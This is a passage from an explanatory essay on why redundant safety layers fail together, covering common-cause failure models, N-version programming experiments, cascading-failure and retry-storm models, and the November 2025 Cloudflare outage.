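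In everyday language, Fukushima was a common-cause failure, but nuclear risk analysts would put its causes into separate categories. A 1983 scheme described by the NRC treats floods and earthquakes as hazards that need their own analysis, and puts shared support systems, such as switchgear, in another category. Modern risk studies generally keep the term "common-cause failure" for subtler links between components, such as a shared manufacturer or maintenance routine. Statistics on those links would not have revealed the danger at Fukushima, because a plant can have few failures of that kind and still have all its generators in the path of the same flood.

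### The beta-factor model

K. N. Fleming introduced the simplest model of these leftover shared causes in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen think it is perhaps still the most widely used. Let Q be the probability that a layer fails when needed, and let β (beta) be the share of those failures that come from a cause common to all the layers. Each layer then fails from a shared cause with probability βQ and from a cause of its own with probability (1 − β)Q.

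Two layers fail together if the shared cause occurs, or if each fails separately:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The result is approximate because the formula double-counts the very rare occasions when a shared failure coincides with separate failures of both layers. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the separate part is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, almost 11 times the 0.0001 that the product rule gives.

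A third identical layer reduces the separate part to 0.009³, less than one in a million, but leaves the shared part at 0.001. The table shows how quickly extra layers stop helping.

| Number of identical layers | All fail, β = 0 | All fail, β = 0.02 | All fail, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00030 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00020 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00020 | 0.00100 |

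Adding identical layers can't bring the result below βQ. In the right-hand column, halving β to 0.05 would lower the figure for two layers to 0.00059, which is lower than any number of layers could achieve at the original β.

Engineers often have too few failures to measure β, so they estimate it from a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has 37 questions about matters such as physical separation and staff training. The answers give a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out the safety action, such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that nobody explains the scores. Improving a system on one or two questions may not change β at all.

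The checklists can also underestimate β for software. Two identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so an input that makes one copy fail is very likely to make the other fail too. Yet one checklist from 1987 gives a β of only about 0.3 to a system with the worst score on every item. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts a later version for software and raises the upper limit to 0.999.

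### The alpha-factor model and current measurements

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every layer. The alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses in its own plant models, allows for shared causes that disable only some layers. *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) defines αₖ (alpha-k) as the fraction of failure events in a group of m components that disable exactly k of them. In a group of three, α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the fractions that disable one, two and all three components, and they add up to 1.

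For a pair, the formula in slides from the NRC has the same form as Fleming's:

P(both fail) = (α₁Q)² + α₂Q

The difference appears with a third component. Using US experience from 1997 to 2015, Ma and Kvarfordt give general values of about 0.02 for both components of a pair failing and 0.005 for all three failing in a group of three. These are fractions of failure events, not the chance that the whole pair or group fails when someone switches it on. Both values are roughly half those from 1991–2005.

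Suppose again that each component fails with probability 0.01. With these values, both components of a pair fail with probability 0.0003, and all three in a group of three fail with probability about 0.00005, so the third component reduces the risk sixfold. In the beta-factor model with β = 0.02, it would reduce the risk only from 0.0003 to 0.0002. The third component helps more in practice because shared failures that disable exactly two of three components are about three times as common as those that disable all three.

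The general values conceal large differences. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates α₂ at 0.0107 for electrically driven pumps that fail to start. It is 0.0347 for failures with environmental causes, such as heat or debris, 0.0194 for those with human causes and 0.0152 for those with design causes. The figures by cause are less certain because they combine data from different kinds of equipment, but the high environmental figure makes sense, since pumps in the same system often share surroundings.

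*Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) uses a probability of 0.00222 that an emergency generator fails to start and an α₂ of 0.0087. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.000019 that both generators of a pair fail from a shared cause. Including separate failures brings the total probability that both fail to about 0.000024, which is about five times the 0.000005 given by the product rule.

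This estimate rests on one event in 2009, when an inadequate procedure stopped both generators at a plant from starting. The US records for 2006 to 2020 contain about 145 failures of single generators but no other shared failure to start. Because the data are so sparse, analysts combine them with a starting estimate from other kinds of equipment, which raises α₂ from 0.0068 to 0.0087.

The result also depends on how plants test their generators. Operators who test both on the same day have one opportunity to find a shared failure. Testing them in turn makes each test a separate opportunity, so the same number of discoveries implies a lower probability of shared failure. Degonish's estimates range from 0.000013 to 0.000032, depending on which arrangement he assumes.

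More data may not settle the matter soon, because shared failures are becoming rarer. The US database recorded 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 and only 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. This decline is good for the plants but makes the remaining risk harder to measure. Ma and colleagues warn that estimates will become increasingly difficult and may require a new method. The next update, planned for 2026, is due to cover 2011 to 2025.

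These figures also describe components of the same kind, such as two similar pumps. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* that the standard models require the components in a group to be alike, so an alpha factor for pumps can't be used to estimate how often an alarm and a human inspector will fail together.

### What to expect after one failure

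When layers share causes of failure rather than failing independently, discovering that one has failed is a reason to trust the others less. In the beta-factor example, finding one layer down raises the chance that a second is also down from 1% to about 11%. For the emergency generators, the chance rises from 0.22% to about 1.1%.

Bäckström and colleagues describe three ways to treat the other redundant components when a plant finds one broken. Analysts can assume that the others are unaffected, assume that they have all failed, or calculate the probability that they have failed given that one has. The first may hide a real danger, and the second ignores the benefit of redundancy. The third is usually the sensible choice if nobody knows why the component broke. If staff then test the others and find that they work, software for monitoring the plant's current risk can go back to treating the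 failure as isolated.

The NRC gives such tests much less weight when it judges how serious a plant's mistake was. Plant owners have often argued that a failure was isolated because the backup worked, or because it didn't contain the same faulty spring or switch. The NRC replies that the real cause may be a poor maintenance process that could have damaged either component. The two positions are compatible, because a successful test is good evidence that the backup works today but weak evidence that the process that damaged the first component would not have damaged the second.

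### Programs written separately

Physical parts wear out, often at different times. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails when an input reaches a mistake someone made in the program. The benefits of redundant hardware therefore don't automatically extend to software, as noted in the abstract of the NASA study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

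N-version programming was meant to provide those benefits. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. The hope was that separate teams would make different mistakes. By the 1980s the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two for signals and points around Gothenburg.

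John Knight and Nancy Leveson thought that separately written versions of a program might not fail independently, since people often make the same errors on a hard problem even when they work alone. To test this, they had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, as reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

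The students all received the same specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment, and were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each student had 15 sets of sample data for debugging, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used different tests for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

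The 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. For each input, the researchers compared 241 results from each program with those of a trusted reference version and counted any discrepancy as a failure. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Most did better than their programmers had predicted.

On some inputs, eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, with their average failure rate of 0.0007, the chance of even one such input among a million would have been less than one in a trillion. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

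Redundancy still helped a great deal. A system that took the majority vote of three versions failed on about 4 in 100,000 inputs, making it about 18 times as reliable as an average single program. If the versions had failed independently, it would have been nearly 500 times as reliable.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment in a series of papers. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after publishing their first results.

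The critics mainly complained that the students had followed a casual process, and argued that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. They also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures weren't sufficient for software on which lives depend, but said they had never claimed otherwise. Their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had published failure rates. Knight and Leveson also cited a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same awkward inputs as programmers do.

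In the critics' own UCLA project, which had six programs in six languages, only one identical pair appeared among the 82 faults that the team removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. In their own experiment, many of the faults that made programs fail together looked unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the programs, but the same inputs triggered them. A voter compares the programs' answers, so two different faults do as much harm as two identical ones if they make both programs fail on the same input.

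That last claim needs qualifying, because if two of three programs give different wrong answers, the voter can detect the disagreement. The critics argued that the system produces a wrong result only if the errors are similar, while Knight and Leveson counted any failure of the majority as a system failure. Knight and Leveson's definition is right for a machine that has to keep working. But at Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed, which stopped the trains safely. Differing errors are much less dangerous than matching ones in a system that can stop safely.

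The best evidence in the dispute came from a larger NASA project, which tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. Its development method was close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. These programs also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The average program failed on 0.6% of inputs and a three-version system on 0.02%, compared with about 0.01% if failures were independent. On these rounded averages, shared failures roughly doubled the failure rate of a three-version system at NASA, but multiplied it by nearly 30 in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The evidence that programs fail together is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much this raises the failure rate.

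In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk, one of whom was among the original critics, still called the question of correlated faults debatable. The cost of writing several versions of a program limited further work for decades. Language models have now made programs cheap to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again.

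### Why hard cases defeat several layers

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical explanation of why redundant components fail together, which assumed that some inputs are harder than others. Their argument applies equally to any layers that handle a stream of cases.

Let θ(x) (theta) be the probability that case x defeats a layer built in a certain way. An easy case has a θ near 0 and a hard one has a θ near 1. Suppose two teams build their layers in that way without any contact. For one particular case, nothing connects their results, so the case defeats both with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of this over all cases. By the definition of variance,

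average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The product rule gives the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between cases. It is zero if every case is equally hard and positive otherwise. So when difficulty varies, even perfect separation between the teams doesn't produce independent failures.

Suppose 90% of cases are easy, with a θ of 0.01, and 10% are hard, with a θ of 0.5. Each layer's miss rate is

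0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

Under the product rule, both layers would miss 0.059² = 0.0035 of cases. The true figure is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025

Both layers miss the same case about seven times as often as they would if they failed independently, and hard cases account for more than 99% of these joint failures. A case that gets past the first layer has a 43% chance of getting past the second, although the second misses only 5.9% of cases overall. To match this result with the beta-factor model, an engineer would need a β of about 0.4, even though the layers share no component or fault.

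A third layer of the same kind would only halve the joint miss rate, to 0.0125, because it would also miss half of the hard cases. If hard cases grew from 10% to 20% of the total, the joint miss rate of two layers would double from 0.025 to 0.050 with no change in the layers themselves, because harder cases make all the layers less effective at once.

### Layers that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to layers built by the same method. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it to layers built by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty for every case. The joint miss rate becomes

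average of (θA × θB) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Covariance measures whether the two difficulties rise and fall together. It is positive if the cases that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other, and the layers then fail together more often than independent layers would. Unlike variance, covariance can also be negative. This happens when each method is good at the cases that are hard for the other, and the layers then fail together less often.

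To see how much this matters, suppose 10% of cases are hard for A only, another 10% are hard for B only, and the rest are easy for both. As before, a layer misses half of its hard cases and 1% of its easy ones. The layers then jointly miss

0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0011

| Relationship between the two layers | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same hard cases | 0.059 | 0.025 |
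| Independent | 0.059 | 0.0035 |
| Different hard cases | 0.059 | 0.0011 |

The best pair lets through less than a twentieth as many cases as the worst, although every layer has the same miss rate. Testing each layer separately could not distinguish these pairs. Testers have to run both layers on the same cases and count how many both miss.

Mixing methods is also a fairly safe choice. If two layers built by method A would jointly miss the same share of cases as two built by method B, one layer of each will jointly miss no more than that, and will miss less unless each case is exactly as hard for one method as for the other. The mixed pair may still miss more than it would if the layers failed independently, because some cases are probably hard for any method.

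Two layers may also look different yet fail on much the same cases. Kelly and Avizienis had programmers work from specifications in three different languages, but the same person had written all three, so Knight and Leveson considered the specifications' independence only "syntactic". If that person had misunderstood the problem, the mistake could have ended up in all three.

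## How does the failure of one part overload the rest?

A cascading failure spreads from part to part as load shifts, as it did between the columns at Champlain Towers South. This distinguishes it from the shared failures of redundant layers. Whether the remaining parts hold depends on how much spare capacity they have and how the load spreads among them, as a few simple models show.

### Equal load sharing

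In the simplest model, the parts that still work share the total load equally. Suppose five parts have capacities of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, which add up to 70. Under a total load of 50, each part carries 10. That is the most the weakest can bear, so all five hold. Under a load of 51, they all fail:

| Step | Parts still working | Load on each | Capacity of the parts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10.2 | 10 |
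| 2 | 4 | 12.75 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 17 | 14 and 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 51 | 18 |

Adding 2% to the load takes the system from no failures to total collapse. The system could never have carried the full 70, because a strong part carries no more than a weak one while both are working.

To find the greatest load such a group can hold, imagine the parts failing from the weakest upwards. At each stage, multiply the number of survivors by the capacity of the weakest survivor:

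- 5 × 10 = 50
- 4 × 12 = 48
- 3 × 14 = 42
- 2 × 16 = 32
- 1 × 18 = 18

The group's strength is 50, the largest result. All the later results are smaller, so once a load above 50 breaks the weakest part, the remaining parts can't hold it, and they all fail.

Groups with the same total capacity can have very different strengths. Five parts with a capacity of 14 each would hold 70. Five parts with capacities of 5, 16, 16, 16 and 17 would hold 64, because the weak part fails early and the other four can easily take over its share. One very weak part can therefore be less dangerous than several slightly weak ones.

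Like the bookshelf with 50 kg of books, the original group can hold its load but may collapse if it loses a part. If the strongest part fails for an unrelated reason, the other four can hold only 4 × 10 = 40, so any load between 40 and 50 would bring them down.

Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart (2018), in *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models*, give a formula for equal sharing. If N parts each start with a load of a, and i of them have failed, the extra load on each survivor is

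a × i ÷ (N − i)

In the example, a is 10.2. The first failure adds 2.55 to the load on each survivor and the second adds another 4.25, so each failure adds more load per survivor than the one before.

### The CASCADE model

A power grid has far too many parts for a calculation by hand, and their loads change all the time. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2005), in *A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure*, therefore made the initial loads random. Their model, called CASCADE, has four steps:

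1. Each part starts with a random load, which is equally likely to be anywhere between a minimum and a maximum.
2. A disturbance, such as a storm, adds the same amount to every part's load.
3. Any part whose load is now above the limit fails.
4. Each failure adds a fixed amount to the load of every surviving part. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no more parts fail.

The extra load can be physical, or it can stand for anything else that makes further failures more likely, such as the strain on operators who are already dealing with several problems.

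Dobson and colleagues give an example with 1,000 parts, each of which fails when its load exceeds 1. The disturbance adds 0.0004 to every load, and so does each failure. They keep the highest initial load at 1 and raise the average by raising the minimum.

| Average initial load | Further failures that each failure causes, on average | Chance that nothing fails | Average number of failures | Chance that all 1,000 parts fail |
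|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 | almost zero |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | 39 | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | about 800 | 80% |

The 0.3% comes from an earlier paper by the same team, *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004). The average numbers of failures follow from the model's formula.

The second column takes only a little arithmetic. When the average load is 0.8, the loads are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, a range of 0.4. A failure adds 0.0004 to each, which overloads any part that was within 0.0004 of its limit. That is a thousandth of the range, so on average it contains one of the 1,000 parts. Writing λ (lambda) for the average number of further failures per failure,

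λ = number of parts × extra load per failure ÷ range of initial loads

At an average load of 0.9, the range is 0.2, so λ is 2. Increasing the average load by an eighth, from 0.8 to 0.9, therefore raises the chance of total failure from 0.3% to 80%.

At the higher load, an incident almost always either stays small or ends in total failure. Once 500 parts have failed, they have added 0.2 to the load of every survivor. That brings even a part that started at 0.8 to its limit, and the load from the initial disturbance takes it past that limit, so all the remaining parts fail.

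### The critical point

Dobson and colleagues explain the change at λ = 1 by treating a cascade like a family tree, in which each failure has λ "children" on average. One initial failure causes λ more, those cause λ² more, and so on. If λ is below 1, the average total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − λ)

The average total is 2 failures when λ is 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At λ = 1, each generation is on average as large as the one before, so the average total grows without limit. A real cascade still ends, because it dies out by chance or runs out of parts. Above 1, the generations tend to grow, so a cascade that doesn't die out early usually makes nearly every part fail.

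The distribution of cascade sizes also changes. Well below the critical point, the chance of a cascade falls roughly exponentially with its size, so very large ones are almost impossible. At the critical point, the distribution follows a power law in which the chance of exactly r failures is roughly proportional to r^(−3/2), so a cascade 100 times as large is only 1,000 times less likely. In the example with 1,000 parts, the chance that at least 100 fail is less than one in a billion when λ is 0.5 and about 7.5% when λ is 1, the latter calculated with a formula from Sloothaak and colleagues.

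Power laws make rare events matter more in risk calculations. If the damage from a cascade is proportional to the number of failures, r, its contribution to the expected damage falls only as r^(−1/2), so a cascade of 1,000 failures contributes a tenth as much as one of 10. If damage rises faster than r^(3/2), large cascades contribute more than small ones. That could happen with blackouts, since a day without power harms each household more when the whole city is out than when only one street is.

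Fifteen years of North American records show that large blackouts are much more common than an exponential distribution would predict. The power-law exponent seems to lie between −1 and −2, a range that includes the model's −3/2 but is too wide to confirm it.

The value of λ also depends on how many interactions there are. It is 1 if a failure has a 10% chance of breaking each of 10 other parts, and also if it has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking each of 10,000 parts. Dobson and colleagues speculate that controlling a grid over the internet could increase the risk of cascades by adding many interactions that are each unlikely.

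Engineers traditionally list the most likely first failures and prepare for each. They can't do this for every possible sequence of failures in a large grid, so Dobson and colleagues suggest also keeping λ safely below 1, whatever starts the cascade. This generally means sending less power through the grid. It also needs repeated attention, because growing demand can slowly push a grid back towards the critical point.

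### The Motter–Lai model

In CASCADE, a part's failure does the same harm however much load it was carrying. In a 2002 model by the physicists Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai, the harm depends on the failed part's load and on the shape of the network. Each part is a node, and its load is the number of shortest routes between other nodes that pass through it. When a node fails, traffic takes the next shortest routes, which may overload other nodes and force further detours.

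Each node's capacity is a fixed multiple of its initial load:

capacity = (1 + α) × initial load

The tolerance parameter, α (alpha), is the margin as a share of the initial load. If α is 0.2, every node can carry 20% more than it does at the start.

Suppose a city has two bridges, one carrying 60 cars a minute and the other 40, and α is 0.7. Under this rule, their capacities are 102 and 68 cars a minute. The busier bridge could carry all the traffic if the other closed, but the quieter one could not, even though both have the same percentage margin. Equal percentage margins protect a network poorly against the loss of its busiest parts, because the quieter parts have less spare capacity in absolute terms.

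Lehmann and Bernasconi (2018), in *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation*, used the same tolerance parameter, α, but sent a failed part's load to randomly selected parts instead of along routes. The model's user sets the average number of parts that receive a share. In a very large system, total breakdown became impossible once α passed a critical value.

The critical tolerance depended on how widely the load spread. When many parts each took a small share, even a modest tolerance prevented a breakdown. With fewer recipients, the risk rose abruptly. With fewer still, it fell again, reaching zero when a single part took the whole load, because each failure could then overload only about one other. Models like CASCADE, in which every failure adds the same load, don't capture this effect. In the same example, such a model gives a critical tolerance of 0.5 however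 widely the load spreads.

Lehmann and Bernasconi also found that harmless failures are a poor guide to the risk of a large one. With a tolerance of 0.5, about 43% of first failures caused no others, whether the load went to two parts or to many, but the chance of total breakdown varied greatly between those cases. An operator who noticed only that single failures often stayed isolated couldn't have told how dangerous the system was.

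### How real grids differ from the models

The main criticism of these models is that they redistribute load differently from real grids. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) calls CASCADE "highly stylized" and its rule for sharing load too simple for power networks. Electric current divides among all available paths according to the laws of circuits, so a line failure can overload a distant line without overloading a nearby one. The Motter–Lai model is open to the same objection because it sends load only along the shortest routes.

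Real blackouts also involve protective equipment that switches off the wrong line, unstable voltages and operators who make mistakes. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their model has identical parts that interact in the same way, and it ignores the time between failures, which may be the only time operators have to stop a cascade.

More detailed simulations have nevertheless found similar behaviour. Dobson and colleagues describe one from 2002 that calculated approximate power flows along each line and adjusted the generators as lines failed. It had a critical point as load rose and could produce power laws like those in the blackout records. Another, by Chen and Thorp, included hidden faults in protective equipment and showed some signs of a critical point. *Examining Criticality of Blackouts in Power System Models with Cascading Events* (2002) used two simulations and an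 early version of CASCADE to study the load at which the average blackout suddenly becomes much larger.

The agreement is encouraging, but much of this work comes from overlapping groups of researchers, and the two detailed simulations used the same simplified equations for power flow. Sloothaak and colleagues provided separate support by proving that the power law still holds under small changes to CASCADE's assumptions. Under equal load sharing, it holds only for cascades that are small compared with the network, because each failure adds more load than the last.

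The idea that a threshold exists therefore seems well founded, but the simple models can't show where it lies in a particular grid.

### Retry storms

Dobson and colleagues point out that CASCADE is also a model of a queue. Suppose a known number of customers will arrive at random times during an hour, and the only cashier starts a little late. The late start corresponds to the disturbance, and each customer's service time corresponds to the load that a failure adds. The number of failures equals the number of customers the cashier serves before first having nobody to serve.

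Queues in computing services, including those that run AI models and their filters, can also grow because a program that waits too long for a reply usually gives up and sends its request again. When many programs do this at once, it is called a retry storm.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 900. If a client (a program that uses the service) gets no reply within one second, it retries, at most twice. A fault stops the service for two seconds, and requests collect in a queue.

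| Second | State of the service | New requests | First retries | Second retries | Total arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stopped | 900 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 2 | stopped | 900 | 900 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 3 | working again | 900 | 900 | 900 | 2,700 |

When the service restarts, 2,700 requests are waiting and another 2,700 arrive in the next second. The service completes 1,000 a second, so the queue grows by 1,700 a second, even though the fault is over and demand hasn't changed.

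If the service answers requests in order, it needs 2.7 seconds to clear those already waiting. Each of them has timed out by the time the service reaches it, and so have the requests that arrived in the meantime. The service works at full capacity but produces no useful replies, so every client keeps retrying and 2,700 requests a second keep arriving.

The service can recover if discarding expired requests uses almost none of its capacity. It then answers 1,000 clients a second who are still waiting, while only 900 new ones arrive, so the backlog shrinks and the retries taper off. The overload outlasts the fault only if the service keeps using its capacity on requests that have already timed out.

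*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's guide for engineers, says that servers in cascading outages commonly waste work on requests after the client has stopped waiting. If a job has several stages, the chapter recommends checking before each one whether the client is still waiting. Refusing a request also uses some capacity, so a service that rejects requests slowly can stay overloaded.

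Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry failed requests. In one of Google's examples, a database is overloaded, and each of the three layers above it makes up to four attempts, the first and three retries. One user click can then cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database.

Crashes make recovery harder still. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a second, but its servers start to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 probably won't help, because the few servers that restart receive all of it and crash again. If only 10% of the servers are healthy at any time, the load has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

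Retries are still useful on most days, when a request fails because of a passing glitch and the second attempt works. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, warns that this makes retries deceptive, because a team that adds them will see its daily error rate fall. But the same change can turn a small outage into a long one.

### Metastable failures

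Engineers call a failure metastable if it continues after its trigger is gone. The term comes from *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), in which Bronson and colleagues grouped outages previously known by names such as "retry storm" and "death spiral". They distinguish three states. A stable system recovers from any temporary overload without help. A vulnerable system works normally, but a temporary overload can push it into the metastable state, where it stays busy but does almost no useful work.

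Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, looked for such failures in hundreds of public incident reports and added one from inside Twitter. They found 22 at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of them. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, though one at IBM lasted over three days. In more than half the cases, engineers had to reduce the load to restore service.

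Huang and colleagues identified 22 cases of metastable failure in hundreds of reports, which suggests that such failures are uncommon but severe. They had to use their judgement, and they mark some of the cases as only plausible. The true share is uncertain because companies mainly publish reports on serious outages and many reports lack detail.

They also derive a simple limit for safe operation. If retries are the only thing that multiplies the load, a service is stable as long as its normal load is below

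normal capacity ÷ the greatest factor by which retries can multiply the load

In the example above, this is 1,000 ÷ 3, or about 333 requests a second. Below that level, the service could handle every request even if clients sent each one three times. At 900 requests a second, it is vulnerable. If clients could retry without limit, no load would be guaranteed to be safe.

In one of the 22 cases, a database that normally ran at 10% to 30% of its capacity had a large load spike and many retries, then recovered on its own once the trigger was gone.

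Few companies want to pay for that much idle equipment. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers. The cache handles 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. If every request then times out, the cache can't refill, so the overload continues.

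The limit is conservative, because a service above it may still recover. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5. Clients waited 9 seconds for a reply and retried up to three times. Demand rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned to 9.5. The queue was still full 600 seconds later.

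The formula guarantees that this server is safe only below 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5 requests a second. Yet it recovered quickly when the researchers cut demand to 8 requests a second. In their mathematical model, the expected recovery time also rose sharply once the queue had room for more than about 75 requests. That is roughly 7.5 seconds of work, close to the clients' 9-second limit for waiting. A shorter queue turns some requests away, but those it accepts are more likely to get an answer in time.

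Without retries, the same model has no metastable state. Its queue drains if demand is below capacity and grows if demand is above it, so the current load alone is enough to predict what will happen. With retries, a server receiving 9.5 requests a second may be working well or not at all, depending on what happened ten minutes earlier.

An overload can also sustain itself by reducing the system's capacity, rather than by adding to its load as retries do. In the Twitter case, a test with very heavy traffic on a busy day lengthened the queues in one of the company's core services. The queued jobs filled the computers' memory, so the software spent more time clearing out old data and less on requests, which made the queues even longer.

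Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that overload is a symptom of metastable failure, not the cause, which lies in how parts respond to one another. A client retries to get its request through, and the server answers everything in its queue to clear it. Both responses are reasonable, but the client's makes the server's problem worse, and the server's makes the client's worse.

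In one simulation, a server could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. After a long enough surge, it used much of its capacity to answer retries of requests it had already served. Giving original requests priority over retries can prevent this without adding capacity. Making clients wait longer after each failed attempt can also prevent it, though users then wait longer too.

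Farahbakhsh and colleagues also studied an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling without the usual signs of overload. This supports their wider definition. For ordinary retry storms, though, their account is compatible with that of Huang and colleagues. The formula gives the load at which a service becomes vulnerable, and the analysis of causes suggests ways to make the service less vulnerable.

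### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between many of the world's websites and their visitors, and blocks attacks. One of its safeguards, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program. On 18 November 2025, this safeguard stopped much of the traffic it was supposed to protect. In an account published the same day, Cloudflare (2025) called the outage its worst since 2019.

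The model judges each request by a set of traits, called features, which are listed in a file. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in its network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database to make it more secure. The change made more of the database visible to the query that built the file. The query's author had assumed that only one part would ever be visible, so the query began to return duplicate entries.

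The software that read the file had a fixed limit of 200 features, partly to stop it using too much memory. The model normally used about 60, so the margin seemed ample. The new file exceeded the limit, and the program crashed because it had no other way to handle the error. Visitors to affected sites began to see error pages between 11:20 and 11:28; the company's account gives both times.

A single update used up a margin of 140 features, and the account doesn't fully explain how. It says the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120. Elsewhere it says that the rows "more than" doubled and that the bad file had over 200 features. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis November 18 2025* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, repeats the growth from about 60 to more than 200 without explaining it.

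The failure was hard to recognise at first. Engineers were introducing the database change gradually, so some updates produced a good file and others a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its network, also happened to go down, and the team suspected a large attack. They stopped sending out new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 a good file had restored most traffic.

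Customers on an older version of the traffic software saw no error pages, but the model gave all their traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who had set Cloudflare to block bots would have blocked many real visitors too. One bad input stopped the newer version altogether and left the older one running with wrong scores, which may be harder to notice.

Other safeguards failed because they depended on the same software. Most users of Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, couldn't log in. Turnstile, a tool for telling people from bots, didn't load. Cloudflare used Turnstile on its own dashboard's login page, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't reach their settings.

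Most of the outage was a common-cause failure, because every machine received its file from the same source. Load became a problem mainly during the recovery. Between 14:40 and 15:30, after the good file was in place, people who had been waiting to log in to the dashboard all tried at once. Their attempts and retries overwhelmed the dashboard, and Cloudflare had to increase how many requests it could handle at a time before it worked normally.

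## Why do loads grow until the margin is gone?

In the CASCADE model, increasing the load by an eighth raised the chance of total failure from 0.3% to 80%. Few operators would knowingly run a system that close to its limit, but systems still reach that point, usually over years and through decisions that look reasonable at the time, such as putting a new deck and barriers on the I-35W bridge. Researchers have offered several explanations, most of them from studying organisations after accidents and one from a simulated power grid.

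### Pressure to save money and effort

Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial safety at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, gave one of the best-known explanations. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes an organisation's work as a point moving inside three boundaries. Crossing one bankrupts the company, crossing another gives the staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

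The point keeps moving because people constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Rasmussen compares this to the random jostling of gas molecules, which has no overall direction. But managers favour the variations that save money, and workers favour the ones that save effort. Both preferences push the point away from the boundaries of bankruptcy and overwork and towards the boundary of safety.

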